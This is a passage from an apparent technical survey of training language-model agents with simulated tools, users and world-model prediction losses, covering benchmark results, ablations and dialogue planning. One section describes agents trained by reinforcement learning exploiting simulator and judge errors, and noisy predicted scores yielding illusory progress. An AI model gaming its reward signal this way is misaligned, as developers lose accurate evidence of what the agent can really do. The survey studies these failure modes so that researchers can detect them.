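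The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point, so the two are best regarded as tied. Three judges ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, but those with close scores could still change places. The training had a clearer effect, adding 4 points to the large model and almost 9 to the small one. This brought the small model close to general models that are probably much bigger.

Search is by far the hardest environment to simulate, and no simulator scored above 37.82 on it. A terminal's reply follows mostly from the files and commands in the history, while a search engine's reply depends on the contents of the web. All three judges also rated facts as the weakest part of the predictions overall.

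Some of what the model learns carries over between environments. When the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, scores rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals. They also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on MCP tools. The team sees this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments behave. But much of the improvement came within the first ten training steps, so part of it may come from the model learning what kind of answer the judge prefers.

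Long and colleagues used parts of the same benchmark with the same judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Trace2Env scored 65.4 on terminals and 70.6 on software, higher than any simulator in the table. The comparison is only approximate because Trace2Env had access to recordings from closely related tasks and the researchers left out some overlapping test cases. The result suggests that a general model with good notes on a particular environment can match or beat a model trained to simulate environments in general.

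### Training agents on simulated replies

A simulator that scores 59 out of 100 might still be good enough to learn from. The Qwen Team tested this by training agents with reinforcement learning inside Qwen-AgentWorld and then evaluating them on real tools.

One experiment used 4,000 simulated tasks based on a few recordings from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant for jobs such as sorting email and managing files. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw. A 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such jobs and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, was the simulator instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the simulator. Lyu and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their imaginary tools mostly returned short, simple answers and had no real counterparts to resemble.

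The results for MCP tools were less straightforward. Tool Decathlon tests agents on multi-step tasks across 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks that involve services such as databases and file systems.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Plain simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Controlled simulation | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Plain simulation helped little. The score rose by the equivalent of about four tasks on MCPMark and fell slightly on Tool Decathlon. In the controlled version, the simulator also received instructions based on recordings of successful runs in real environments. These instructions can specify the contents of a database, the agent's permissions and the final state that counts as success. They can also make the simulator create difficulties, for example by returning an error, splitting a result over several pages or completing only part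 of a batch of operations.

The team says plain simulation failed because it lacked grounding, meaning the simulator didn't know enough about the environment to reply faithfully. That agrees with the results from WebShop and Trace2Env. But the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. An agent trained on a real system with deliberate faults might have gained as much by practising recovery.

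Tang and colleagues compare simulated and coded environments more directly. Their method, TRUSTEE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model to generate the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and score the results. They trained small agents this way and compared them with agents trained in EnvScaler's programs. BFCL is a benchmark of tool calls, and the other two columns cover parts of τ²-bench.

| Agent | Training | BFCL, multi-turn | Retail | Telecom |
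|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 39.9 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | EnvScaler | 44.5 | 42.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | TRUSTEE | 46.4 | 45.6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32.1 | 27.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | EnvScaler | 38.8 | 29.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | TRUSTEE | 35.6 | 28.1 | 16.7 |

Neither kind of environment is clearly better. TRUSTEE's simulated environment did better with the larger agent, which was the same model as its simulator, while EnvScaler's coded environment did better on two of the three tests with the smaller agent. Training the larger agent took 30 hours with TRUSTEE and 170 with EnvScaler on the same hardware. TRUSTEE also raised the difficulty as the agent improved, and its BFCL score was 41.5 without this, so the comparison tests a training schedule as well as a type of environment.

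### Fictional worlds for search

To train search agents, the Qwen Team created about 1,000 fictional worlds. They had stopped trying to imitate the real web because no simulator can reproduce what is on it. One world, for example, has a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands and invented models. Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows, which language models fill with facts. A database query produces an answer, and a language model then writes a question that has that answer. Automatic checks make sure that the facts look realistic and can't be found online. During training, the simulator generates search results and web pages that agree with the database.

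An agent can't answer questions about invented things from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to learn falsehoods, because the facts concern things that don't exist. In a simulation of the real web, it could mistake an invented fact about a real company for a true one. The database also gives the simulator a fixed state to stay consistent with, which it lacks when it imitates a real search engine.

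After training in these worlds, the 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in tables with information from the real web. The score combines how many of the table's cells the agent finds and how many it gets right. A much larger agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, it reached 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the agent trained in the fictional worlds. The simulator had instructions to keep search results vague so that the agent would have to open the pages, and the agent trained this way went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. The agent trained with the live engine often found what it needed in the search results, and it went down to 1.5 pages per task.

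This shows that a simulation can teach a useful habit that the real environment doesn't reward as strongly. It is weaker evidence that simulated search is inherently better than real search, because a developer could get a similar effect by shortening the live engine's results before the agent sees them, and the agent using the live engine might have caught up after more than 60 steps.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

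The agents that Li and Long and their colleagues used for their replay tests had not been trained in the simulators, so they ran into the simulators' mistakes by accident. Reinforcement learning would make an agent seek them out. Suppose that the simulator of ALFWorld accepts "put" 90% of the time, although the real game always rejects it, and that the correct command, "move", works 80% of the time in both. Training in the simulator would favour "put", raising the agent's average score there from 0.8 to 0.9, but its success rate in the real game would fall from 80% to zero.

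The same thing can happen with a simulator that predicts only a number, such as the score a machine-learning experiment would get if someone ran it. Such a simulator has no state to keep consistent, and it can save a lot of computing time. But suppose an agent proposes 20 changes to a program, none of which helps, so every version would really score 70. If the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the 20 will be about 73.7 on average. An agent that picks the version with the highest prediction will then appear to have made progress. Systematic errors are worse, because training can lead the agent toward whatever type of experiment the simulator overrates, and averaging more predictions of the same kind won't remove the error.

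A separate judge doesn't solve the problem if it sees only the simulated transcript. Once the simulator has written that the tissue box is on the shelf, the run looks like a success. The judge also makes errors. Tang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter judge on 410 tool-use attempts with known answers, and 28% of those it accepted were wrong according to the answer key. Some of these may be errors in the key, since the researchers checked 20 attempts that it had marked as wrong and found half were correct. EnvScaler's checks on the final records are less likely to accept a false success, but they depend on the records being correct. In a simulated environment, a check could pass or fail because of the kind of silent error that Liu and colleagues found.

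Contact with the real environment protects against this. The Qwen Team, Lyu and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all evaluated their trained agents outside the simulator used for training, so the agents' gains can't come entirely from exploiting it. Exploiting the simulator could still have made those gains smaller than they would otherwise have been. Replaying a sample of successful runs on the real tools during training would show how much, since a growing gap between simulated and real success would mean that the agent is learning the simulator's mistakes. That requires a real system that is safe to act on, and developers often use a simulator because they don't have one.

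## Training the policy to predict its environment

The recorded replies that train a simulator can also train the agent, but the usual loss mask excludes them. Several methods from 2026 remove part of this mask, so that one network serves as both the policy π(a | h) and a model of the environment's factor P(x | h).

A deployed agent still writes only its own actions, and the methods below don't use its predictions to plan, so any benefit must be indirect. Learning which outputs follow which commands may change the network in ways that help it choose commands. Most of these methods train the network to predict and act at the same time, but the Qwen Team used two stages, with Qwen-AgentWorld as a starting point for agents.

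### ECHO

In *ECHO* (2026), Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues train agents that work in a terminal. Their 8-billion-parameter model often solves the task in fewer than 15% of attempts, and it learns little from the rest under GRPO. Yet even a failed attempt contains real file listings, error messages and test results.

ECHO keeps the GRPO loss and adds a second term:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env

L_env = − (1/|O|) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

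Here O is the set of environment tokens in a run, and the sum covers those that serve as targets. One update works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and unit tests give each attempt a reward of 0 or 1.
2. The network reads each complete transcript once and computes a probability for every token in it.
3. The probabilities of the agent's own tokens go into the usual GRPO loss.
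4. The probabilities of the terminal's tokens go into L_env.
5. A single change to the weights reduces the weighted sum of the two losses.

The second step adds almost no computation, because GRPO already processes the terminal's text to compute the probabilities of later commands. The targets leave out the warnings that the harness adds after a malformed command. These are fixed phrases, and the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. The agent writes the commands itself, so the training data also avoid the problem of demonstrators' hidden knowledge.

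The weight λ is small, and the extra term's influence shrinks as the model learns. If the model gives each terminal token a typical probability of 0.75, L_env is about 0.29, and with λ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.014. When the typical probability reaches 0.93, the term is about 0.004.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. At 0.1, performance levelled off or fell. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into producing useless terminal output that was easy to predict.

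This looks like an agent choosing dull commands to make its predictions come true, but ECHO contains no direct incentive to do that. If ℓ(a) is the prediction loss after command a, the gradient of its expected value is

∇E[ℓ(a)] = E[∇ℓ(a)] + E[ℓ(a) · ∇log π(a | h)]

Minimising the last term would make commands with predictable output more likely. ECHO omits this term because it takes the commands in the transcript as given. The shared weights therefore probably caused the collapse. Large updates for predicting output also change the probabilities of commands, and once nearly every attempt fails, GRPO has little signal to correct those changes.

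The main test was TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, each attempted five times. The table shows pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After GRPO | After ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

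For the two models without demonstrations, ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 23 to 48. The paper gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for each score, so the larger model's gain is fairly clear, but the smaller model's could be partly due to chance.

The fine-tuned model gained only one more successful attempt. It had already learned from about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, ECHO did raise its success rate from 63.5% to 73.1%, so the extra training had some effect that didn't carry over to the harder benchmark. The value of λ may also have affected the result. The paper's appendix lists it as 0.02 for the fine-tuned start, although the main text gives 0.05 for all reported runs.

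Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that ECHO partly replaces demonstrations by teaching the policy how terminals respond. On the held-out tasks, ECHO without demonstrations did as well as GRPO with them (63.7% and 63.5%). On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed half the gap.

They also measured how well the models predicted terminal output in runs by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 and 0.35 to 0.25 on two less familiar sets. GRPO alone hardly changed it. This is good evidence that ECHO teaches the model some of the terminal's dynamics. However, the models predicted each token with the true earlier part of the output in view, which is easier than writing a whole reply, as a tool simulator must.

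The researchers then switched off the reward and trained the best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model on terminal output alone for up to 100 more steps. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. For these sets, the researchers kept only runs in which every tool call was valid, and they report the best result reached during the extra training. The gains are surprising because nothing in this training marks a command as good or bad. They should be checked against a control trained for just as long on the wrong output.

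### Choosing the targets

Four related methods train on environment text at a different stage from ECHO or choose their targets more selectively. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) proposes ActObs, which changes the mask during supervised fine-tuning and leaves the later reinforcement learning unchanged. The other three add a prediction loss during reinforcement learning, as ECHO does: PaW, from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026); EnvRL, from *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026); and DGS-WM, from *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

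| Method | Extra targets | Result, compared with the same training without them |
|---|---|---|
| ActObs | All terminal output in recorded runs | TerminalBench-2.0 after GRPO: 7.2% vs 5.6% (4B model), 11.0% vs 12.3% (8B model) |
| PaW | Replies to the 75% of actions the agent was least sure of, and only tokens it gave a probability of 20% or less | ALFWorld: 77.9% vs 70.0%. WebShop: 68.6% vs 60.6% (1.5B model) |
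| EnvRL | The whole next observation, and the agent's action given the observations before and after it | ALFWorld: 77.4% vs 72.8%. WebShop: 67.0% vs 56.8% (1.5B model) |
| DGS-WM | Sentences or page sections that best support the agent's next response | Gains in question answering and WebShop |

ActObs gives terminal tokens the same weight as the agent's tokens. In the 50,000 recorded runs that Zhang and colleagues used, terminal output made up about 45% of the text. Right after fine-tuning, ActObs had no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 4.4% compared with 4.5% on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 7.9% compared with 9.2% on the larger one.

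The differences appeared after GRPO. The smaller ActObs model did better on single attempts. The larger one did slightly worse on single attempts but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21. On a code-editing benchmark, which neither training stage had covered, ActObs led by 4.2 points with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before training, even though the mask only excludes that output from the loss. At first, updates that improve actions and updates that improve predictions point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 steps they are almost unrelated, so training on actions no longer helps prediction. ActObs prevents this decline. Models trained with it also kept more variety in their commands' arguments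 and file paths during GRPO, which helps when an agent gets several attempts. Making the ordinarily fine-tuned model's output equally random did not close the gap.

The same paper includes an independent test of ECHO. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% with ECHO and 12.3% with GRPO, while the smaller model scored 5.9% with ECHO and 5.6% with GRPO. The original paper also reported a weak result for ECHO when training started from a fine-tuned model. Together, these results suggest that ECHO helps mainly when a model has not yet learned from terminal demonstrations.

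### Noise and the weight of prediction

Predicting every token is wasteful when an observation contains details that nobody could know in advance, such as the random product codes that fill WebShop's pages. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on a target token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, so the least predictable tokens have the most influence. PaW uses 1 − p as the loss, which gives a gradient of p(1 − p). If a product code has a probability of 0.01 and a more informative word has 0.15, their gradients are 0.99 and 0.85 under cross-entropy, but about 0.01 and 0.13 under PaW's loss. The word then has roughly 13 times as much influence as the code.

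When Lu and colleagues put cross-entropy back into PaW, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO without any prediction loss. ECHO and EnvRL also use cross-entropy but report gains, probably because they give the prediction loss less weight. PaW multiplies its prediction loss by 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward, so the weight is close to 1 while the agent is failing. ECHO uses 0.05, and EnvRL starts at 0.1 or 0.2 and declines to zero. At a starting weight of 0.4, EnvRL's small model scored 72.3% on ALFWorld and 57.8% on WebShop, close to GRPO alone. The papers scale their losses somewhat differently, but all three report settings in which prediction interfered with learning the task.

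EnvRL also trains on inverse dynamics, where the model predicts an action from the observations before and after it. In the airline example, it might see a reservation for Friday followed by one for Saturday and have to write the call that changed it. The model is thus learning to predict the agent's own text from the environment's text. On WebShop, either objective alone gave most of the gain, with 64.5% for predicting observations and 66.0% for inverse dynamics. On ALFWorld, the scores were 73.5% and 71.9%, close to GRPO's 72.8%, and only the combination reached 77.4%. The standard deviation across three training runs was almost 4 points on ALFWorld, so the smaller differences could be noise.

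DGS-WM looks for the parts of an observation that the agent will use. It splits the observation into sentences or web page sections, computes how probable the agent's actual next response would have been given each piece alone, and keeps the pieces that score well above the average. If the flight search in line 4 had returned ten flights, the entry for the 9:05 departure would best support the offer in line 6, and the assistant would learn to predict only that entry.

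This rule relies on what the agent did next, even if that was wrong, so an assistant that offered the wrong flight would train on the wrong entry. Two facts that matter only in combination could also both score low. Ran and colleagues nevertheless report improvements across several tasks, model sizes and training algorithms. They also found that ECHO sometimes did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

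None of these methods trains the agent to predict a user's replies. People can phrase the same answer in many ways, so unpredictable tokens would probably be a worse problem in user replies than in terminal output.

### Training on the wrong observations

An agent that improves after learning to predict its environment may have improved for another reason, since any additional training can change how a model writes, how long it reasons or how often it repeats itself. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by using incorrect prediction targets.

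The training data were 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the history and an action, then wrote its reasoning and a prediction of the next observation. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that their meanings can be compared, measured how similar the prediction was to the recorded observation. The reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trained Qwen on these rewards. Qwen received no reward for completing household tasks and did not attempt any until the final test.

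The researchers compared this training with two controls. In the mismatched-target control, they shuffled the observations across examples, so each prediction had to resemble the result of some other action. In the coin-flip control, the reward was 0 or 1 at random. On 1,200 new steps, a separate model judged how often each version correctly predicted the effects of actions.

ALFWorld can supply a list of the actions that are possible at each step. The table shows results with and without this list.

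| Training | Success with list | Solved in 64 attempts, with list | Success without list | Solved in 64 attempts, without list | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48% | 56.20% | 0.02% | 1.09% | 45.75% |
| True targets | 37.30% | 83.94% | 8.95% | 52.92% | 57.00% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.52% | 70.80% | 27.25% |
| Coin flips | 30.41% | 87.23% | 14.34% | 74.09% | 52.75% |

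With the list, training on mismatched targets kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success, and training on coin flips kept 73%. Yet the model trained on mismatched targets predicted correctly less than half as often as the one trained on true targets. Without the list, training on true targets did worse than either control. The paper's error bars reflect the choice of tasks, not variation between training runs, so a 5-point gap could partly come from one unusual run.

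Self-distillation, a second training method, gave a similar result. A fixed copy of the model is given the next observation, and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities. With the list, the success rate was 29.29% after training with true observations and 26.69% after training with mismatched ones.

The true targets raised prediction accuracy by only 11 points on ALFWorld, which may be too little to affect the agent's choices. On ScienceWorld, the science game that other researchers have also used to test simulators, they raised accuracy from 36.67% to 71.67%, but success rose only from 0.73% to 1.65%, compared with 1.14% for mismatched targets and 1.25% for coin flips. This is a poor test of whether better predictions help, though, because the agent failed almost every attempt.

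In the plain policy gradient, a coin-flip reward raises a response's probability as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero and it is not obvious why a model should learn anything from it. The training also included a small entropy term, which usually encourages varied output, and a penalty for moving far from the original model. These may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effects.

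The change in behaviour is clearer. With the list, the untrained model failed to execute any action on 63% of steps, because its output was malformed or the action was impossible. After training, this share fell to between 14% and 20% in all three versions. The share of steps spent repeating earlier cycles fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%. An agent that fails to act on most steps has a lot to gain from such changes, regardless of what it knows about its environment.

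The rewards still mattered to some extent. When Che and colleagues shuffled the similarity scores among the attempts in each group, success fell from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and the list, and from 34.55% to 31.72% with mismatched targets. A mismatched target is still a real ALFWorld observation, so matching it may teach the model what observations look like in general.

### How far the audit applies

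The audit weakens the common argument that an agent which improves after prediction training must have benefited from a better model of its environment. It doesn't show that ECHO's gains are spurious, because Che and colleagues used different training methods. They rewarded complete predictions or used self-distillation, while ECHO applies cross-entropy to each token of the real output, alongside a reward for solving the task.

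The audit also uses a different baseline, an untrained model that often fails to act at all. ECHO, PaW and EnvRL compare their agents with ones that have already had the same amount of reinforcement learning on real tasks. GRPO should already have taught those baseline agents to write valid commands and avoid pointless loops, so these general benefits are less likely to explain a further gain. The audit's criticism applies more strongly to ECHO's results without a reward, because the baseline there is the same model before the extra training.

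Lu and colleagues ran the most relevant control, since they corrupted the targets while keeping the task reward. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW, true observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW, shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW, random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Most of PaW's gain disappeared when the observations no longer matched the actions. This is the best evidence among these studies that the content of the prediction matters. The random-token control is weaker than it looks because random tokens usually have a probability close to zero, and PaW's loss gives such tokens almost no gradient. This version therefore received very little extra training. Shuffled observations are a fairer control because much of their text is still predictable from the words before it, but they may have produced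 smaller updates than the true observations.

The controls for ActObs are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues replaced the terminal output in their fine-tuning data with output from other runs or with unrelated production logs of the same length and format. The table shows results on TerminalBench-2.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning | One attempt | At least one success in four |
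|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| ActObs | 7.9% | 16.1% |
| ActObs, output from other runs | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| ActObs, unrelated logs | 7.9% | 16.9% |

Training on output from other runs clearly hurt performance, but before GRPO, training on the true output had no measurable advantage over training on unrelated logs. The advantage of ActObs appears only after GRPO, and Zhang and colleagues report no GRPO runs from the corrupted versions, so these controls don't show whether that advantage depends on correct observations.

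The false output may also have done harm mainly because the model read it, rather than because the model had to predict it. If it replaced the true output in the transcript, the model saw it before each later command and could have learned to ignore the terminal. This fits the model's behaviour, since it repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for normal ActObs. Unrelated logs might do less harm because they are easy to tell apart from real output.

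Che and colleagues cite a study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that gives some further support for a link between prediction and action. In that study, models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later GRPO training. A cube has simple, deterministic rules and every move depends on its exact state, so accurate prediction may matter more for the cube than for household tasks where the possible actions are listed.

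Learning the true dynamics seems likely to help modestly when the agent also learns from a task reward, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The missing experiment is to run ECHO with shuffled terminal output. To avoid the problem with the ActObs controls, the agent would have to keep reading the true output before each command, and the shuffled output would serve only as a prediction target in a separate copy of the transcript. This would require an extra pass through the network. Researchers would also have to check that the shuffled targets change the weights about as much as the true ones. Because most of the gains are smaller than 10 percentage points, they would need several training runs with each kind of target.

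## Planning and learning with a model of the conversation

ECHO and similar methods train a network to predict its environment but never use the predictions to choose an action. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) extends this training to customers' replies in τ²-bench, again as preparation for ordinary reinforcement learning. Model-based reinforcement learning in the strict sense also uses the predictions to train on imagined steps or to look ahead before each action.

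Researchers have tried both planning and learning with a model of the conversation. The clearest evidence with live users comes from a 2018 system for booking movie tickets, which planned with short codes instead of free text. Newer systems plan in free text, but their developers have mostly tested them with language models playing the users.

### Learning from imagined dialogues

The classic way to train on imagined steps is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in the early 1990s. Applied to an assistant, it repeats three steps:

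1. The assistant talks to a real customer and updates its policy from the result.
2. The conversation joins the training data for a model of the customer, which learns to predict replies and rewards.
3. The assistant holds K imagined conversations with this model and updates its policy from those too.

The fine-tuned user simulators described earlier stayed fixed while the assistant trained. Dyna keeps updating its model with data from people as the policy changes, so the model can learn about new situations and changes in how customers respond.

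*Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this loop to booking movie tickets. Its world model was a small neural network that took a summary of the dialogue and the agent's last move, and predicted the user's next move, the reward and whether the dialogue would end. Each move was a code such as `request(theater; moviename=batman)`, built from 11 types of dialogue act and 16 kinds of information. The world model generated no text, and other modules translated between codes and sentences. The agent learned its policy by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible move.

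In the main test, the agents learned from live conversations with people who were each assigned a booking goal. The users could give up at any time, and at the end they reported whether the booking had succeeded. The table shows success rates averaged over two training runs.

| Agent | After 100 real dialogues | After 150 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 0.0% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| 5 imagined dialogues per real one | 46.2% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
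| 10 imagined dialogues per real one | 55.6% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

The paper also describes each run as having 150 dialogues, which is hard to reconcile with the last column. But planning has a large advantage in every column.

Planning also gave the policy more updates per real dialogue, which could explain part of the gain. Peng and colleagues report that extra updates helped every agent, but that the planning agents still performed better.

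Further comparisons used a rule-based user simulator in place of people. After 100 dialogues, the agent without planning succeeded 42.6% of the time, and the agent with ten imagined dialogues for each one with the simulator succeeded 66.2% of the time. An agent with ten times as many simulator dialogues succeeded 79.4% of the time, so imagined dialogues provided about 64% of the benefit of that extra data.

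The model had to keep learning for this benefit to last. When Peng and colleagues froze it after its initial training, the planning agent still led after 100 dialogues, with 58.8%. After 300, it had 64.1%, while the agent without planning had 64.8% and the planning agent whose model kept learning had 78.4%. Poor imagined dialogues did little harm early in training, when the policy was weak, but were likely to hurt a good policy, so the researchers reduced K late in training.

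Two follow-ups from the same year, *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* and *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (both 2018), aimed to make planning more robust and adaptive. *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) addresses exploration within the same loop. *An Efficient Dialogue Policy Agent with Model-Based Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that models that process one exchange at a time simulate users inaccurately. It replaces them with a transformer that models the whole dialogue, and adds a module for how users' preferences depend on their intentions.

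### Beliefs about the user's hidden state

A summary of the dialogue may leave out what the customer wants or feels. In a POMDP, the agent can handle this with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state. Dialogue systems used beliefs long before language models. According to *Conversational Agents* (2022), the uncertain state in those systems included the user's goal, the user's last dialogue act and the dialogue history.

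After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Suppose the airline assistant puts the probability that a customer is impatient at 30%. Asking a question makes 20% of patient customers impatient, so after the assistant asks one, the probability is 44%. The customer then answers with one word, as 60% of impatient customers and 20% of patient ones do, and the probability rises to 70%. The assistant might now make an offer instead of asking again.

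This calculation takes the dynamics as known. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) also keeps a distribution over the dynamics and plans with both. In tests with simulated users, the estimates of the dynamics improved during the interaction, but the paper left a comparison with model-free learning to future work.

Developers can also train language models to infer the hidden state. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), a fixed "teacher" network estimates the user's state and supplies the reward, while the policy receives only a separate estimate. This is meant to make the policy learn about the user instead of exploiting the reward model. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for actively inferring the user's traits.

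*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) generates a user's hidden state together with the dialogue. A model given the state writes the ideal replies, and an assistant given only the transcript learns from them. If nothing in the transcript reveals the state, the problem of the prize and the frog could recur.

These are all the agent's beliefs about the user, and they help it predict the user's reply. An evaluator also has beliefs about the agent, such as whether it checked the fare before making an offer, and these affect the score the evaluator gives. A user who rates the conversation has both a hidden state and beliefs about the agent, and a full model of the rating would need to include both.

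### DreamCUB

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Chat*, combine a model of the user with imagined training in free text. Their system, DreamCUB, appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It describes a dialogue as a POMDP with these parts:

- The observation is the dialogue so far, including the user's latest message.
- The hidden part, which the paper calls the user's belief, consists of emotion, sentiment and intention. Sentiment is a score from negative to positive.
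- The action is a strategy, such as informing or asking a question, followed by a reply.

The world model infers the hidden part, predicts the user's next message and state, and scores the result. Its components and the policy all start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. The world model first learns to recognise emotion and sentiment from labelled texts, including reviews and social media posts.

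The training objective for the world model is

Σₜ { E[ log p(oₜ | bₜ) + log R(rₜ | bₜ) ] − E[ KL( q(bₜ | oₜ) ‖ p(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ] }

where b is the hidden part, q is the network that infers it and p is the model's own prediction. The first term is high when the inferred state makes the user's words probable, and the second when it explains the reward. The last term, a KL divergence, measures how far the inferred state is from what the model would have predicted from the previous state and the agent's action. The whole sum is a lower bound on the log probability of the observations and rewards, given the actions. It equals that log probability if the inferred states match the true distribution.

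DreamCUB repeatedly updates this model, trains the policy with PPO on imagined dialogues of up to 16 steps, and collects new experience. Conversations in the training set, DailyDialog, average 7.9 messages, counting both speakers, so the model may have to generate dialogues much longer than a typical example.

The table shows results on DailyDialog. Macro-F1 averages accuracy scores over the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reply in the dataset.

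| Method | Emotion (macro-F1) | Strategy (accuracy) | Reply (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a fixed set of dialogue states | 14.4 | 64.1% | 21.8 |
| DreamCUB | 50.9 | 67.8% | 29.1 |
| Without the world model | 43.4 | 62.1% | 17.9 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 63.6% | 18.3 |
| Without the user's state when predicting messages | 41.4 | 61.1% | 19.3 |
| Without the user's state in the reward | 48.4 | 64.1% | 28.6 |
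| One network as policy and world model | 38.0 | 58.3% | 17.7 |

Removing the user's state from message prediction hurt DreamCUB's performance far more than removing it from the reward. Zhao and colleagues write that model-based training without this state still beats the baselines, but the version that predicts messages without it falls below the fine-tuned baseline on strategy and ROUGE-L. DreamCUB also did badly when its policy and world model shared one network. ECHO and PaW produced gains with a shared network, but they only add a prediction loss to a policy, whereas DreamCUB's network also had to generate the imagined users.

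These scores are weak evidence of whether the policy plans well, because they only compare single replies with the dataset. The reward model learned from the same kind of comparison, with the dataset's replies as good examples and sampled ones as bad. A policy could therefore score higher by imitating the dataset more closely, without improving how conversations turn out. In one example, the clerk in the original dialogue quotes a hotel room at 308 dollars a night, and DreamCUB quotes 458. DreamCUB's reply has the right strategy and tone, but the model had no price list to consult.

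The paper also gives no score for predicting the user's next message, the part that makes imagined dialogues possible. Zhao and colleagues explain that open-ended messages are hard to score and instead show one example, in which the model predicted "What went down?" and the real message was "What happened?"

The reported experiments used no live users. The algorithm takes each opening message from a dataset. In the human evaluation, ten interns rated replies from ten dialogues and gave DreamCUB 3.98 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.65 for the best baseline. The interns judged what someone else might feel on reading the replies and did not talk to the system themselves.

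### Looking ahead before replying

An agent can also use its model at the moment of choosing. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible conversations. Before line 6 of the Denver conversation, an assistant could proceed as follows:

1. It writes a few candidate replies, such as an offer and a question about price.
2. It picks a candidate to explore, and a user model writes a possible answer.
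3. The simulated conversation continues for some turns, and a reward function scores it.
4. The score updates the average for that candidate, and the search returns to step 2.
5. When time runs out, the assistant sends the reply with the highest average.

Step 2 favours candidates with a high value of Q + λ√(ln N / n), where Q is the candidate's average score, N is the number of simulations so far and n is how many of them tried this candidate. Suppose the offer averages 0.6 after eight tries and the question averages 0.5 after two. With λ = 0.5, their values are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the question next.

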